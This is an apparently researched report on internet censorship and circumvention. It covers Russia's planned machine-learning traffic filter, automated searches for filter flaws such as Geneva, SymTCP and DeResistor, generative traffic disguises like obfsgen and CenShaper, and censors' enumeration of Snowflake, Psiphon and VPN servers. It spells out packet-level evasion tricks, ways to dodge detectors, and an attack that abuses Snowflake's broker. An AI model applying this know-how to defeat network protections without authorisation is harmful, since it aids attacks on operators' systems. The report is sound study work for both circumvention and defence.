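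This description fits either design. A model on Roskomnadzor's own computers could analyse records from the TSPU and send back new signatures or addresses, which would add little to the boxes' work. This seems more likely, because industry sources say some overloaded TSPU boxes already let traffic through unfiltered. But "infrastructure" could include the boxes, and Roskomnadzor has money for more equipment. Russia's budget for the next three years sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, about 26 times the cost of the machine learning system.

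Other Russian plans for AI are easy to confuse with this filter. In April 2024 the newspaper Kommersant reported that Roskomnadzor wanted to use AI to maintain its register of banned information, which involves judging content rather than traffic. In October 2026 the Digital Development Ministry proposed using AI to find and block VPNs. According to Meduza, experts warned of mistaken blocking, especially early on.

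The ministry's draft set a target of blocking 95% of VPNs, but officials later removed it. Russia also has two conflicting official targets for 2030, one of 92% and another of 96%. These percentages are hard to interpret because blocking 95% of VPN apps by name could leave the most popular one working, while blocking 95% of VPN traffic would require control over the few services that carry most of it. Neither 2030 target limits how many ordinary connections the filter may block, and a censor that ignores that number can reach almost any blocking rate.

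Outside researchers could test which design Russia uses by setting up a new proxy on an address that no one has used for circumvention. They would connect to it through a TSPU, varying the traffic shape but keeping the address and opening bytes the same. If connections with some shapes failed within minutes and others didn't, the filter would probably be scoring live flows. If every shape worked for days and then all of them failed at once, a new signature or address rule would be more likely. The tests would also need to include ordinary traffic to measure what the filter blocks by mistake.

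## Programs that search for gaps in the censor's filters

Researchers can also automate their experiments on filters. A program searches for mistakes in how the filter reads packets by sending altered versions of a forbidden request until one gets through. Anyone who knows of such a mistake can use it to reach a blocked site without a proxy.

### How a filter loses track of a connection

TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the bytes in a stream so that the receiver can put packets back in order. A filter that searches for banned names or words has to reorder them too, so it keeps a record of each connection, including the number of the byte that should come next. Because it follows a huge number of connections at once, it usually runs a simpler version of TCP than ordinary computers do. It also can't determine which packets will reach the server, since a sender can set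 a packet to expire between the filter and the server.

*SYMTCP* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to exploit this. A user can send an "insertion packet", which the filter accepts and the server ignores, or an "evasion packet", which the server accepts and the filter ignores. For example, Snort, an open-source program for inspecting traffic, treats a connection as closed when it sees a reset packet whose number falls within a range. Linux, which runs a large share of web servers, acts on a reset only if the number is exactly the next in sequence. A reset with a different number in Snort's range therefore makes Snort stop following a connection that the server keeps open. Censors generally let through packets that don't belong to any connection on record, so the user can then request a banned page.

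### How Geneva evolves a strategy

Researchers used to work out such tricks by hand. *Geneva* (Bock, Hughey and colleagues, 2019) automated the work with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them. Geneva runs on the user's computer and changes packets as they leave or arrive. It can drop a packet, duplicate it, split it in two, or tamper with a field in its header. A strategy combines these actions with a trigger that specifies which packets to change.

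Geneva builds its strategies from a small set of actions because a program that could flip any bit would take far too long to find anything, while one that started from known tricks might only rediscover them. Even with this set, Bock and colleagues estimate that there are at least 2⁸⁹ strategies with nine actions, so Geneva can't try them all.

Against real censors, each run began with 200 random strategies of three actions each and lasted at most 50 generations. Each generation had three steps:

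1. **Variation.** Some pairs of strategies swap parts, and most strategies undergo a random mutation, such as an extra action or a different trigger.
2. **Fitness.** Geneva uses each strategy to make a forbidden request through the real censor. It does this twice and keeps the lower score. A completed connection earns points and a censored one loses many. Triggers that never fire also cost points, and once a strategy works, so do extra packets and extra actions.
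3. **Selection.** Geneva draws a few strategies at random, copies the fittest into the next generation and repeats this until the generation is full. Weak strategies occasionally survive, which keeps the search from settling too early.

Geneva improved its strategies gradually, even though the censor's response is nearly all-or-nothing. It first found triggers that fired on useful packets, then learned to avoid breaking its own connections, and then found changes that confused the censor. In laboratory tests, it always found a working strategy within 10,000 candidates. A purely random search found none until the researchers supplied working triggers, and then found one in 100,000.

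### Success rates and how long they lasted

In China, 23 of 27 runs succeeded, and a run took four to eight hours. Geneva failed only when the researchers heavily restricted which header fields it could change. They also tested it on the Indian provider Airtel and on a system that intercepted HTTPS connections in Kazakhstan in the summer of 2019. These are some of the success rates:

| Strategy | China | India (Airtel) | Kazakhstan |
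|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Send a faulty decoy before the real request | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Send a faulty reset after the connection opens | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Split the request into two pieces | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Split the request into three pieces | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The decoy is a copy of the request with a wrong checksum (the number that lets a receiver detect damage) and an overstated header length. The GFW doesn't verify checksums, so it accepts the decoy. The overstated length makes it treat the start of the request as part of the header, so it doesn't recognise a web request. If the request starts at byte 1,000 of the stream, the GFW now expects a later byte. The server discards the decoy because of the checksum and still expects byte 1,000. When the real request arrives with that number, the server answers it and the GFW ignores it.

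Splitting a request into three pieces worked in China even though the last piece still contained the whole banned word. Bock and colleagues could not fully explain why, and they thought a person would have found this strategy very hard to devise.

Some strategies lasted for years. *DeResistor* (Amich, Eshete and colleagues, 2023) found that the decoy strategy still worked in 92% of attempts from three Chinese cities. *Towards Automated DNS Censorship Circumvention* (2026) reports that splitting also still works in China for DNS queries sent over TCP. Some strategies that researchers had devised by hand had stopped working by 2019. Starting from copies of one of these, Geneva found working replacements in four generations, or 20 to 40 minutes. Geneva also worked on filters its designers had not studied. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* reports that in 2022, researchers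 outside Turkmenistan used it to find five new strategies against that country's filters, all of which worked every time.

Changing packets doesn't help if the censor drops everything sent to a site's address. Amich and colleagues had to leave google.com out of their tests in China for this reason. Many packet-changing strategies also require administrator rights on the user's device. *GET /out* (2022) avoids this by changing the text of web and DNS requests instead of packet headers. Its algorithm found 77 strategies for unencrypted web requests. According to Lantern, 56 of them worked against Airtel, 29 in Kazakhstan and 22 against China's keyword filter. These strategies are less useful now that most sites use HTTPS. A server can also change packets for its users without any change to their software. Lantern reports that Psiphon does this.

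### SymTCP starts from the server's code

Geneva works without access to the filter's code or the server's. SymTCP uses the server's code, which is available because Linux's source code is public. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of real input and records the conditions for each path through the code. One path might require a correct checksum and an out-of-range sequence number. A solver then finds a packet that meets those conditions, which avoids searching through the 2¹⁶⁰ possible values of a basic TCP header.

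Wang, Zhu and colleagues marked 38 places where the Linux code discards a packet. Their program, SymTCP, generates packets that reach those places and packets that Linux accepts, then sends them through the filter along with a banned keyword. If the filter doesn't react, it has probably processed the packets differently from Linux.

SymTCP produced 56,787 candidate packets in about an hour, according to Lantern. Of the 10,000 that the researchers tested, 4,587 evaded the GFW, 652 evaded Snort and 6,082 evaded Zeek, another open-source inspection program. Many of these packets exploit the same flaw, and the researchers counted 14 new strategies.

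SymTCP does most of its work offline, while Geneva sends thousands of requests through the live censor. But SymTCP can only find ways in which a filter differs from the server software it has analysed. It also relies on the filter always reacting to the same packets in the same way, but the GFW lets about 3% of forbidden requests through for no apparent reason. Neither program uses a neural network. Geneva learns by trial and error, and SymTCP doesn't learn.

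### Detecting the search

Bock and colleagues expected censors to fix their filters, perhaps after using Geneva to find the flaws themselves. Some fixes would take a lot of resources. For example, the GFW deletes its record of a connection when it detects a reset, and following those connections for longer could require much more computing power. A censor could also detect the search and make useless strategies appear to work.

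MESA Lab has worked on detection, and an internal research note describes decision trees and similar models that use features such as a flow's size, its largest packet and its number of resets. According to Lantern, MESA tested them on Geneva's traffic and on ordinary traffic from two public datasets, CICIDS2017 and MAWI. The models reached an ROC-AUC of about 1.00, which means that a randomly chosen Geneva flow almost always scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The most useful feature was flow size, which averaged about 150 bytes for Geneva and 1,000 to 30,000 bytes for ordinary traffic.

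The detector would probably do worse on a real network. Flows of 150 bytes are typical while Geneva is searching for a strategy, when most requests fail. Loading a page with a finished strategy produces a much larger flow, because the whole page arrives. As with AEGIS, the two kinds of traffic came from different recordings, which may have inflated the score. Real networks also carry many tiny flows from failed connections and automated scans. Geneva's traffic is presumably very rare, so even with a low false positive rate, most of the flows the detector flagged would not be Geneva's.

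Amich and colleagues built a similar detector that combines its results from successive flows from the same address. It identified a machine running Geneva after two flows. They then built DeResistor, which lowers a strategy's fitness score if it is easy to detect. DeResistor also runs a copy of the detector and, when that copy flags a test request, pauses the search until the user has made an ordinary connection. With these changes, the search finished without the detector gathering enough evidence to block the machine.

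In China, the share of flows that the detector flagged fell from 96% to 45%, but much of this drop came from mixing in ordinary connections. If one unflagged connection followed each flagged request, the 45% rate means the detector still flagged about 82% of the test requests. DeResistor also needed at least eight generations to find good strategies, compared with about four for Geneva.

The researchers then let each side adapt. A simulated censor caught DeResistor again after retraining on its traffic. DeResistor escaped by pausing after every test request and updating its own detector, and retraining the censor once more did not help the censor. Both sides were the researchers' own programs, and no one has shown that the GFW looks for Geneva.

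Detecting Geneva's search may not help a censor much. One researcher can run Geneva on a rented server and share the strategies it finds, so blocking that server doesn't affect the people who use them. The censor would have to detect the strategies themselves. This would be easy for some of the stranger ones, which set combinations of header flags that no normal program uses.

### AI models as programmers

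Geneva can only recombine the actions its designers gave it. A general AI model can also read code, write new test programs and suggest changes that nobody has listed in advance. There is little public evidence that either side has used one to find flaws in a filter or a circumvention tool.

The most relevant paper is Zohaib's *CircumVolve* (2026), on using large language models to discover evasion strategies. Lantern includes it in a short list of papers that its protocol designers should read, so at least one developer takes the idea seriously.

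Other documented uses are in research and monitoring. Lantern's index of the Geedge leak, *What the Geedge/MESA leak reveals about censor capability*, contains 880 findings in a form that language models can search. Lantern has also made a collection of 410 research papers available to AI assistants, which can combine it with data on current blocking. *CensorAlert* (Zohaib, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to analyse reports of blocking from forums, chat groups and measurement platforms. This could help developers notice a new block sooner, but they still have to find its cause and write the fix. Developers very probably use coding agents for routine work, as other programmers do, but no one has measured whether repairs to circumvention tools have become faster.

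No public document shows a censor using a coding agent to reverse-engineer a circumvention tool. The Geedge files are weak evidence either way, because the breach seems to have happened in late 2024, before coding agents could do much long work on their own. The AppSketch system in those files automates part of the job, but it analyses an app's traffic, not its code.

The shortage of public cases probably doesn't mean that the models are incapable. In August 2026, Risky Bulletin reported that US agencies had warned of attackers using AI to write exploit scripts for Siemens industrial controllers. Finding flaws in a network filter is similar work, and censors and circumvention developers both have reasons to keep their results secret.

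### Open tools and secret filters

Most circumvention tools are open source, while filters are secret until someone leaks their code. Ablove and colleagues call the Geedge leak the first leak of a commercial DPI system's source code. If AI makes code analysis easy, a censor can have an agent examine every new release of a tool for behaviour that would identify its servers, such as the 50-byte limit that once exposed Shadowsocks servers. Outsiders can't examine a secret filter's code, so they have to send packets and observe the results, often from a machine inside the country. Bock and colleagues found that China had made it much harder for non-residents to rent such a machine, a problem that a coding agent can't solve.

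MESA already studies what its opponents publish. According to Lantern, a June 2024 survey reviewed public circumvention research so that MESA could fix flaws in the GFW before outsiders exploited them. Another survey, summarised in Lantern's *Pluggable transport (Tor PT framework)*, assessed which published active probing methods were worth using in real projects. Language models could speed up both tasks.

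Open code also helps the tools. Developers can run the same kind of agent before a release and fix the flaws it finds, and a small volunteer team may gain more from this than a state laboratory with paid engineers. Some designs remain useful even after the censor has read the code. *Censorship Evasion with Unidentified Protocol Generation* (Wails, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can generate a different encrypted protocol for each proxy, so knowing one protocol doesn't reveal the others. SymTCP found flaws in the GFW with access to the server's code but not the GFW's.

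When a censor's code leaks, the censor loses much of its advantage. Ablove and colleagues presented their analysis of the leaked Geedge code in August 2026, eleven months after the leak. Coding agents could shorten such a delay. Because Geedge sells the same product to several governments, a flaw in it might be exploitable in all of those countries. Risky Bulletin reports that researchers expect circumvention tools may eventually exploit the bugs. But Geedge can also search the code for bugs, and it knows which parts it has changed since the leak.

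Until more of the censor's code leaks, easier code analysis probably helps the censor more, because it can read more of the circumvention tools' code than developers can read of its filters. That advantage may not last long for flaws that developers can fix as quickly as they fixed Shadowsocks in January 2022. The researchers who devised that fix had no access to the filter's code, but an AI agent could have helped them design and run their experiments faster.

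## Disguising proxy traffic with generative models

A censor can recognise a proxy even when the proxy alters a few packets to confuse a filter, because the overall pattern of packet sizes and timing stays the same. Developers can respond by reshaping the traffic, but first they have to decide what it should look like.

### Random shapes and shared imitations

ScrambleSuit and obfs4 add random padding, and sometimes random delays, so that each proxy's traffic has a different shape and a censor can't detect every proxy with one fingerprint. But random packet sizes are unusual, and a neural network can learn to recognise them.

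Proxies blend in better if they all imitate something ordinary, such as a Skype call or average TLS traffic. But no imitation is perfect, and a censor that becomes a customer of one proxy can record its traffic, find a flaw and use the flaw to detect all the others. ProxyShaper, a recent tool that reshapes the first ten TLS records after the handshake, is vulnerable to this attack because it uses the same model of TLS traffic for every proxy.

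Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi (2026) found in *CenShaper* that real servers' traffic rarely resembles the internet average, which is another problem with imitating it. An address whose traffic looks like a blend of the whole internet may stand out, unless it belongs to a content network such as Akamai that hosts many sites.

### Searching for traffic that a classifier accepts

Developers can also search for any pattern of packet sizes and delays that the censor's classifier lets through. *Amoeba* (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Amoeba chooses a size and a delay for each packet. If the waiting data does not fit, the rest goes into the next packet, and if there is space left over, Amoeba fills it with padding. It earns a reward when the classifier accepts the flow so far, and it loses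 points for padding and delay. It needs no information about the classifier except these decisions.

The researchers recorded visits to 25,000 popular websites with and without Tor, then did the same with a V2Ray tunnel. Six kinds of classifier separated proxied from direct traffic almost perfectly. On average, Amoeba got 94% of its flows past a classifier it had trained against. In 11 of the 12 tests, padding made up 39% to 65% of the bytes sent.

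Training would be much harder against a real censor. Amoeba trained for 300,000 steps, with a verdict at each one. With a tenth as many verdicts, its average success rate fell to 79%. A real censor doesn't announce its verdicts, so Amoeba would have to infer them from which connections fail, and each failure could get a proxy address blocked. The disguised flows also worked reliably only against classifiers similar in design to the one Amoeba trained against, so a censor could defeat them by switching to a different kind.

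The censor could also retrain its classifier on Amoeba's traffic. Liu and colleagues accept that this would make the disguise useless until Amoeba trained again, and they don't know whether repeated retraining would eventually favour either side. The censor probably has the easier job, because it can download the tool and generate as many examples as it needs in private, while the developers have to send thousands of test flows through the censor's live filter. Amoeba also learns to produce traffic that one classifier misses, which may look quite different from ordinary traffic.

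### Sending on a schedule

Two tools from November 2026, obfsgen and CenShaper, imitate ordinary traffic instead of attacking a particular classifier. Both also change how transmissions are timed.

Most existing tools wait until the browser or the website sends something, then pad, split or delay it. Wu and colleagues, who built obfsgen, call this application-driven shaping. This method can only make bursts larger and pauses longer, but a proxy's bursts are already too large and its pauses too long, so the random delays in obfs4 made its timing easier to detect.

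With schedule-driven shaping, the tool follows a plan that sets the time and size of each record. Data waits in a buffer until a record is due. The tool then fills the record with as much of that data as fits, pads any remaining space, and sends it even if no data was waiting. Suppose an ordinary server would answer a request in 10 milliseconds, but a proxy takes 40 to fetch the page. The proxy can send a record full of padding after 10 milliseconds and put the page's data in later records, which hides the extra delay.

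Of 30 disguises that circumvention tools were already using, Wu and colleagues in October 2026 classified 27 as application-driven, three as mixed and none as fully schedule-driven. Researchers had built eight schedule-driven prototypes, including SkypeMorph and StegoTorus. Some took their schedules from simple statistics, which miss longer patterns, such as a reply to a request sent many records earlier. Others replayed recorded connections, and a censor can learn to recognise a limited set of recordings.

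### obfsgen learns from a whole network

obfsgen creates new schedules with a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce similar ones. It works as follows:

1. The researchers kept 26 million of the TLS connections they had recorded at their campus gateway. They discarded those with incomplete handshakes, missing data or too few data records.
2. They turned each record into a token with two parts. One part is the record's size and direction, sorted into 153 ranges, and the other is the pause before it, sorted into 22. They subtracted the network's travel time from the pauses so that the model would learn how quickly programs respond and ignore how far apart the machines are.
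3. They trained a model with 7 million parameters to predict each token from all the earlier ones. A special token marks the end of a connection.
4. To make a schedule, obfsgen draws a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the history and repeats until it draws the end token.

To check whether the long history mattered, Wu and colleagues altered ordinary flows in 59 ways, such as deleting or swapping records, and compared the alterations in pairs. In 95.5% of pairs, the model's scores agreed with the best classifiers about which alteration was easier to detect. Measures based on two neighbouring records agreed with the classifiers in 82% to 85% of pairs, and measures based on single records in 64% to 69%.

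The user's computer and the proxy have to follow the schedule together, although each receives the other's records after a delay. In obfsgen's synchronous mode, both ends compute the same complete schedule from a shared secret number and take strict turns, so their records never cross in transit. But records cross in 39% of real flows. The asynchronous mode allows this by having each end choose its next record based on what it has sent and received. Sometimes both ends end up waiting for each other, so obfsgen needs a deadline after which one of them chooses again.

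Wu and colleagues tested obfsgen against three kinds of censor. The table gives the highest AUC any of their classifiers reached, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The percentages are the share of flows that classifier caught at a false positive rate of 0.6%.

| What the censor does | Ordinary tunnels | obfsgen, synchronous | obfsgen, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for known tunnels (blocklisting) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.56 (1.6%) | 0.58 (1.8%) |
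| Flags whatever looks unusual (allowlisting) | 0.97 (18.4%) | 0.61 (3.0%) | 0.64 (1.7%) |
| Trains on output from a copy of the model (white-box) | Not applicable | 0.84 (5.2%) | 0.76 (7.8%) |

The white-box censor is a realistic threat because every user needs the deployment's model, and a censor can sign up as a user. But at the 7.8% rate, the voting formula requires about 5,600 flows to one server, compared with 32 for obfs4. A less strict threshold might require fewer.

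A better model would solve only part of this problem, because some of what the white-box censor detected came from the way the two ends take turns. When the researchers replayed real campus flows through obfsgen without the model, the censor still reached an AUC of 0.71 in synchronous mode and 0.65 in asynchronous mode.

obfsgen is also slow. With a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, data waited in the buffer for another 64 to 100 milliseconds. The typical connection delivered about 3 kilobytes of useful data per second from the proxy, a third of what the test program was trying to send, and more than half of the bytes were padding. At that speed, a one-megabyte page would take over five minutes. The prototype can spread a user's data over as many as 16 connections, but then a censor could look for an unusual number of open connections. Computing power is less of a problem, since one processor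 core can shape 23 to 72 megabits per second without a graphics card.

### CenShaper gives each proxy a different server to imitate

Hussain and colleagues started by measuring how much real servers differ, using about 12 million connections at an American internet provider. They described each connection by its first 20 data packets after the handshake and calculated distances between connections. For two servers A and B, their measure is

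H = 1 − (average distance within A + average distance within B) ÷ (2 × average distance between A and B)

If connections to the same server are 71 units apart on average and connections to different servers are 100 apart, H is 1 − 71 ÷ 100, or 29%. That was the median for two randomly chosen servers, but the median was only 0.36% for servers of the same service at different addresses. Servers also changed little over three days.

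CenShaper lets a provider give each proxy a realistic traffic shape that differs from the others. It uses decision trees that learn general patterns of TLS traffic from 8,000 connections to many servers. To imitate a particular server, it keeps the trees but replaces the frequencies stored in them with those from 160 recorded connections to that server, so the provider doesn't have to train a new model for each proxy.

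The user's computer and the proxy derive a random seed from the secret they share after the TLS handshake. Each uses it to generate the same schedule for the first 20 data packets, so they don't need to exchange extra messages that a censor might notice. Hussain and colleagues chose decision trees partly because they use whole-number counts, whereas a neural network can give slightly different results on different hardware. After 20 packets, CenShaper passes data through unshaped. Stopping there avoids most of obfsgen's loss of speed but doesn't protect against a classifier that examines more of the connection.

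In the main test, an automated browser visited 2,000 websites through five proxy protocols. Hussain and colleagues adapted Xue and colleagues' nested-handshake detector and trained it on ordinary TLS and unshaped proxy traffic. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected between 85.6% and 89.7% of unshaped flows, depending on the protocol, but only about 3% of flows shaped by CenShaper. At a 5% rate, it detected over 97% of unshaped flows and about 17% of shaped ones.

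That detector had never trained on CenShaper's traffic, so the 3% figure applies only to a censor that hasn't adapted. The researchers also trained a different classifier on shaped flows that imitated up to 100 servers. The last column below applies the voting formula to this classifier's results, assuming independent errors and an accepted error rate of one in a million.

| Imitations the classifier trained on | Flows caught at a 1% false positive rate | Flows needed to judge one server |
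|---|---|---|
| Only those of other services | 8.2% | About 5,600 |
| Some of the same service, but a different server | 42% | About 170 |
| All of them, including the one tested | 77% | About 50 |

Proxy traffic is so rare that even the 77% rate would not justify blocking single flows, but a censor that could combine 50 flows would have strong evidence against a server. The 77% rate also depended partly on timing measured to the millisecond, before the network had added its own delays. Without timing, the rate was 56%.

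### Who has to learn from whom

If all of a provider's proxies share one disguise, a censor can learn to detect them all by studying one proxy. If each proxy imitates a different service, the censor needs examples of nearly every imitation. It can get them by signing up to use each proxy, but then it learns the proxy's address and can block that address without a classifier. The 77% result therefore matters most if the provider reuses an imitation at a new address, or if someone leaks the recordings behind the imitations. obfsgen is more vulnerable to leaks, because one copy of a deployment's model helps the censor against every proxy that uses that model.

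Retraining is also harder for the censor than for the provider. The provider can replace a blocked proxy's imitation by recording 160 connections to another server, but the censor cannot learn to detect the new imitation until it has obtained examples. However, CenShaper leaves some traces whichever server it imitates. The 8.2% detection rate is about eight times what random guessing would achieve, and a censor that studied many more proxies might learn to recognise those traces better.

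Large providers could also run short of servers to imitate. Hussain and colleagues excluded servers with too few recorded connections or very long pauses, and the 295 servers in their evaluation belonged to only 177 services. A longer recording would supply more, but a provider with thousands of proxies might still have to imitate some services twice, which would make the 42% result relevant.

A censor could also check whether the shape of traffic fits its destination address. For example, traffic that looks like a major video service but goes to a cheap rented server would be suspicious. Hussain and colleagues think this favours the provider, because the censor would have to collect examples from many services and keep them up to date. That may underestimate the censor, which could label examples automatically from its own network's traffic, since almost all TLS connections in their data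 named the site in the SNI field.

### Getting a new disguise to users

A new disguise helps only once users have it. The Tor Project proposal *Integrate new pluggable transport* notes that many responses to blocking require a new release of Tor Browser, which takes effort to produce and may itself be censored. Two systems let developers change a tool's protocol without replacing the whole app.

*Proteus* (Wails, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes protocols in short specification files that the user's software and the proxy can both load. According to Lantern, a Proteus server can run several versions at once and detect which one a user has, so users don't all have to update at the same time. But developers have to write these files in a special restricted language and can't reuse existing code.

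*Just add WATER* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses WebAssembly, a format for programs that can run on almost any device. Developers can write a module in an ordinary programming language and send the same file to users of different apps. The researchers turned an existing Shadowsocks program into a module by adding 142 lines of code. They then applied the published patch against the GFW's 2021 filter to the module without modifying the patch.

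The module ran at about 46 megabits per second on the test machines, 2% of the speed of the normal program, mainly because WebAssembly can't use the processor's built-in encryption hardware. That is still fast enough for most home users. A malicious module could leak a user's data, so Chi and colleagues recommend that apps run only modules signed by a trusted developer.

CenShaper runs as a WATER module. A provider could send users a new imitation as a profile of about 173 kilobytes, with no new code. But running the handshake in WebAssembly delayed the user's first TLS message by about 11 milliseconds, compared with one millisecond in an ordinary proxy program. A censor might be able to detect the longer delay. Hussain and colleagues suggest moving the slow calculations out of the module. Lantern, an established developer, has also written a WATER module for a protocol called *MIRAGE*.

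These systems speed up delivery, but developers still have to find out what the censor is detecting. WATER could have delivered the fix for the GFW's 2021 filter sooner, but researchers would still have needed about ten weeks to find it. The censor can also download each update and retrain on it, or block the servers that deliver it, as Geedge did with several V2Ray apps.

### Finding realistic traffic to copy

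Neither obfsgen nor CenShaper has faced a national censor in a published test. The researchers built the test classifiers themselves, and the ordinary traffic came from one campus and one American provider. Real networks also add irregular delays. Wu and colleagues found in their tests that strong variation in delay made even replayed real connections look less normal to the model, so they recommend training on the network where people will use the tool.

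Recording real traffic to train a model is hard in the countries where circumvention tools are needed, because their providers usually have no access to an operator's network there. Recordings from abroad may share features that reveal their origin, and a censor that noticed those features could detect many imitations at once. A model trained on one user's traffic would avoid this problem, but it would have far fewer examples to learn from and could expose that person's habits if it leaked.

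CenShaper uses small samples, which makes local recording more practical. Hussain and colleagues suggest that volunteers who already run OONI's censorship tests could do this recording, since each test opens real connections to websites and the software already logs some sizes and times. In October 2026, OONI received tests from 556 networks in Russia and 48 in Iran, but only 19 in China.

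## Finding and blocking proxy servers, sellers and users

Disguising traffic doesn't protect a proxy if the censor knows its address. A censor can learn addresses by signing up as a user, as China did with Tor's bridges, and block them without examining any traffic. It can also pressure the people who sell circumvention tools, or make other apps check whether a VPN is running on the phone.

### The address distribution problem

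A provider has to give each user the address of at least one proxy, and it usually can't distinguish a real user from a censor posing as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 300 proxies and gives each account three at random. Each account has a 99% chance of missing a given proxy, so *n* fake accounts together learn about 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the addresses. A censor with 100 accounts learns about 63% of them, and one with 300 accounts learns about 95%.

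Providers therefore try to make fake accounts harder to create, for example by requiring a payment, an invitation or the solution to a puzzle that is hard for software. AI models can solve many such puzzles, and they could run thousands of accounts that each write like a different person, though none of the attacks described below needed AI for this. Invitations and payments are harder to fake because the censor has to exploit someone's trust or spend money for each one.

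A provider can also use blocks to identify users who may be passing proxy addresses to the censor. When a proxy is blocked, everyone who knew its address is a suspect, especially users whose proxies keep getting blocked. rBridge, a design from 2013, hands out Tor bridges according to users' reputations, which depend on whether their earlier bridges were blocked. A trained model could also use other clues, such as accounts that signed up together, but a censor could respond by delaying its blocks.

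Censors can also find proxies by scanning the internet, without going through the provider. In 2013, researchers scanned the internet on two ports and found 86% of Tor's unlisted bridges. Newer proxies that don't respond to unrecognized clients are much harder to find this way.

### Asking Snowflake for its proxies

Snowflake's proxies are short-lived, so any list of them should soon go out of date. A central server, the broker, pairs each user with a proxy. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* tested how much a censor could learn by repeatedly requesting proxies from the broker. Two programs did this for 48 days in May and June 2025, with the faster one sending a request about every ten seconds. They never connected to the proxies and stored only a scrambled form of each address. The researchers stopped early when a shutdown in Iran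 sharply increased demand for Snowflake.

The programs found 21,443 addresses. One found 13,152 from a pool that averaged about 160,000 proxies a day. The other found 8,291 from a pool of about 2,400 that can also serve users behind restrictive routers. Its total exceeded the pool's size because proxies came and went. The number of new addresses per 1,000 answers fell from 67 in the first week to 18 in the last. The broker favours proxies with spare capacity, so it kept returning the same large ones, and 1% of the proxies accounted for roughly a third of the answers.

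A list of these addresses went out of date fairly slowly. A list last updated on a given day covered 79% of the proxies seen the next day and about 65% of those seen two weeks later. If a censor had blocked every address as the programs found it, a user at the end of the period would have failed about 25 times on average before getting a working proxy. At three seconds per attempt, the interval the researchers used in a simulation, this would have taken a little over a minute.

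Blocking whole networks looks far more damaging to Snowflake. The average number of failures rises to 1,349 for one pool and 3,014 for the other, or between one and three hours of trying. But the censor would have to block every network where a proxy had ever appeared, including those of Amazon and Cloudflare, which host many popular sites. A less disruptive option is to block only the 5% of networks where proxies appeared most often. That would block just over half of the proxies, none of the 100 most popular websites and about 3.5% of the top million. If half of the broker's offers then failed, a user would need one extra attempt on average, so this narrower block would slow Snowflake down without stopping it.

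Blocking does little harm to websites because 83% of the proxies were in the networks of internet providers, which mostly serve homes. The researchers didn't count other harm, such as the loss of direct calls to people on those networks.

The researchers also simulated a stronger censor with 32 fake users, each asking for a proxy once per second. In 30 simulated days, the censor found 95% of the proxies, and 86% of real users' requests failed at least once. Half of the affected requests succeeded within three retries, but the worst 1% needed more than 100. The rate at which proxies came and went mattered most. When the researchers quadrupled it, only 31% of requests failed at first. When they cut it to a quarter of its original value, almost all did, and the typical affected request needed 14 retries.

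A censor can pose as a volunteer too. Proxies report how many users they are serving to the broker, which gives priority to those with the fewest. In the simulation, two fake proxies that reported serving −1 users and contacted the broker for work every second received about 20% of all requests. A real attacker could use such proxies to record users' addresses or block their traffic.

Snowflake's developers began rejecting negative numbers in April 2026. They have also written code that lets the broker set how often each proxy may request work, which keeps large, stable proxies from crowding out the rest. They don't limit how often users may request a proxy, because many people can share one IP address and honest users often need several attempts.

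AI would add little to this attack. The fake users were ordinary scripts, and Snowflake doesn't check whether a user is human.

### Geedge's hourly blocklist

Geedge had automated a similar attack on Psiphon to supply its hourly blocklist. According to Lantern, the list held 70,000 to 73,000 addresses at the time of one fault report. In an earlier test by MESA, a shorter list of more than 10,000 addresses collected by its researchers delayed a Psiphon user from getting online by at least three minutes.

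Commercial VPNs can be easier targets because their apps download a list of servers. The leak contains a copy of ProtonVPN's 127-entry list and signatures for blocking the service. Another file covers 38 servers for a family of smaller VPN brands and includes private keys for them. MESA also had a project to recognise ranges of cloud addresses that host proxies, which would let a censor block a group of servers before finding each one.

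The Psiphon addresses came from a Geedge system called CyberNarrator, which the files describe as learning them automatically. It may not have used a trained model, since a program that runs the Psiphon app and records its connections would also "learn" addresses. Geedge's own descriptions are poor evidence on this point, because the company reportedly told trainers on its Myanmar project to present CyberNarrator only as a black-box machine learning capability, partly to hide internal details. Lantern grades that finding as medium confidence.

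Censors can also use a list of proxies to find the people using them. Geedge's standard traffic log has fields for the phone number, SIM card and handset behind each connection, and Lantern found the same fields in the version used in Myanmar. If an operator fills them in, a simple database search for a proxy's address could list its users. AI could help with harder cases, such as linking one person's activity across several phones, but the files Lantern describes here don't show Geedge doing that.

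Providers can also automate by replacing servers faster than the censor can list them. CensorLess, by Kang and colleagues, runs proxies as small cloud functions whose instances last at most 15 minutes on Amazon's service. It regularly creates new proxies and sends users their addresses through the old ones. The researchers estimate that 300 proxies cost under $3.50 a day, 97% less than the cheapest earlier system. This method, too, uses no AI. A censor with an account would presumably receive the new addresses too, so cheap rotation works best when the provider can also keep fake users out.

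### China's airports

In China, many people buy access from small underground sellers known as "airports", probably after the paper plane in the Shadowsocks logo. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who get round the firewall. They found that 55% used airports, 55% ran their own proxies, and some did both. Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month.

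The sample isn't representative of Chinese users. A trusted group posted the survey on X, Telegram and a GitHub forum about circumvention between October 2024 and January 2025, so it mostly reached people who already followed the subject. The survey probably overstates how many people set up their own proxies, since doing so takes some skill. The researchers don't expect it to overstate the use of "airports", the services that sell access to proxies.

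Researchers found 3,431 active sites for "airports", as commercial proxy services are known in China, by reading advertisements on Telegram and scanning web domains. They call this a conservative minimum, but one seller may run several sites, and people in the field told them that there are several hundred sellers.

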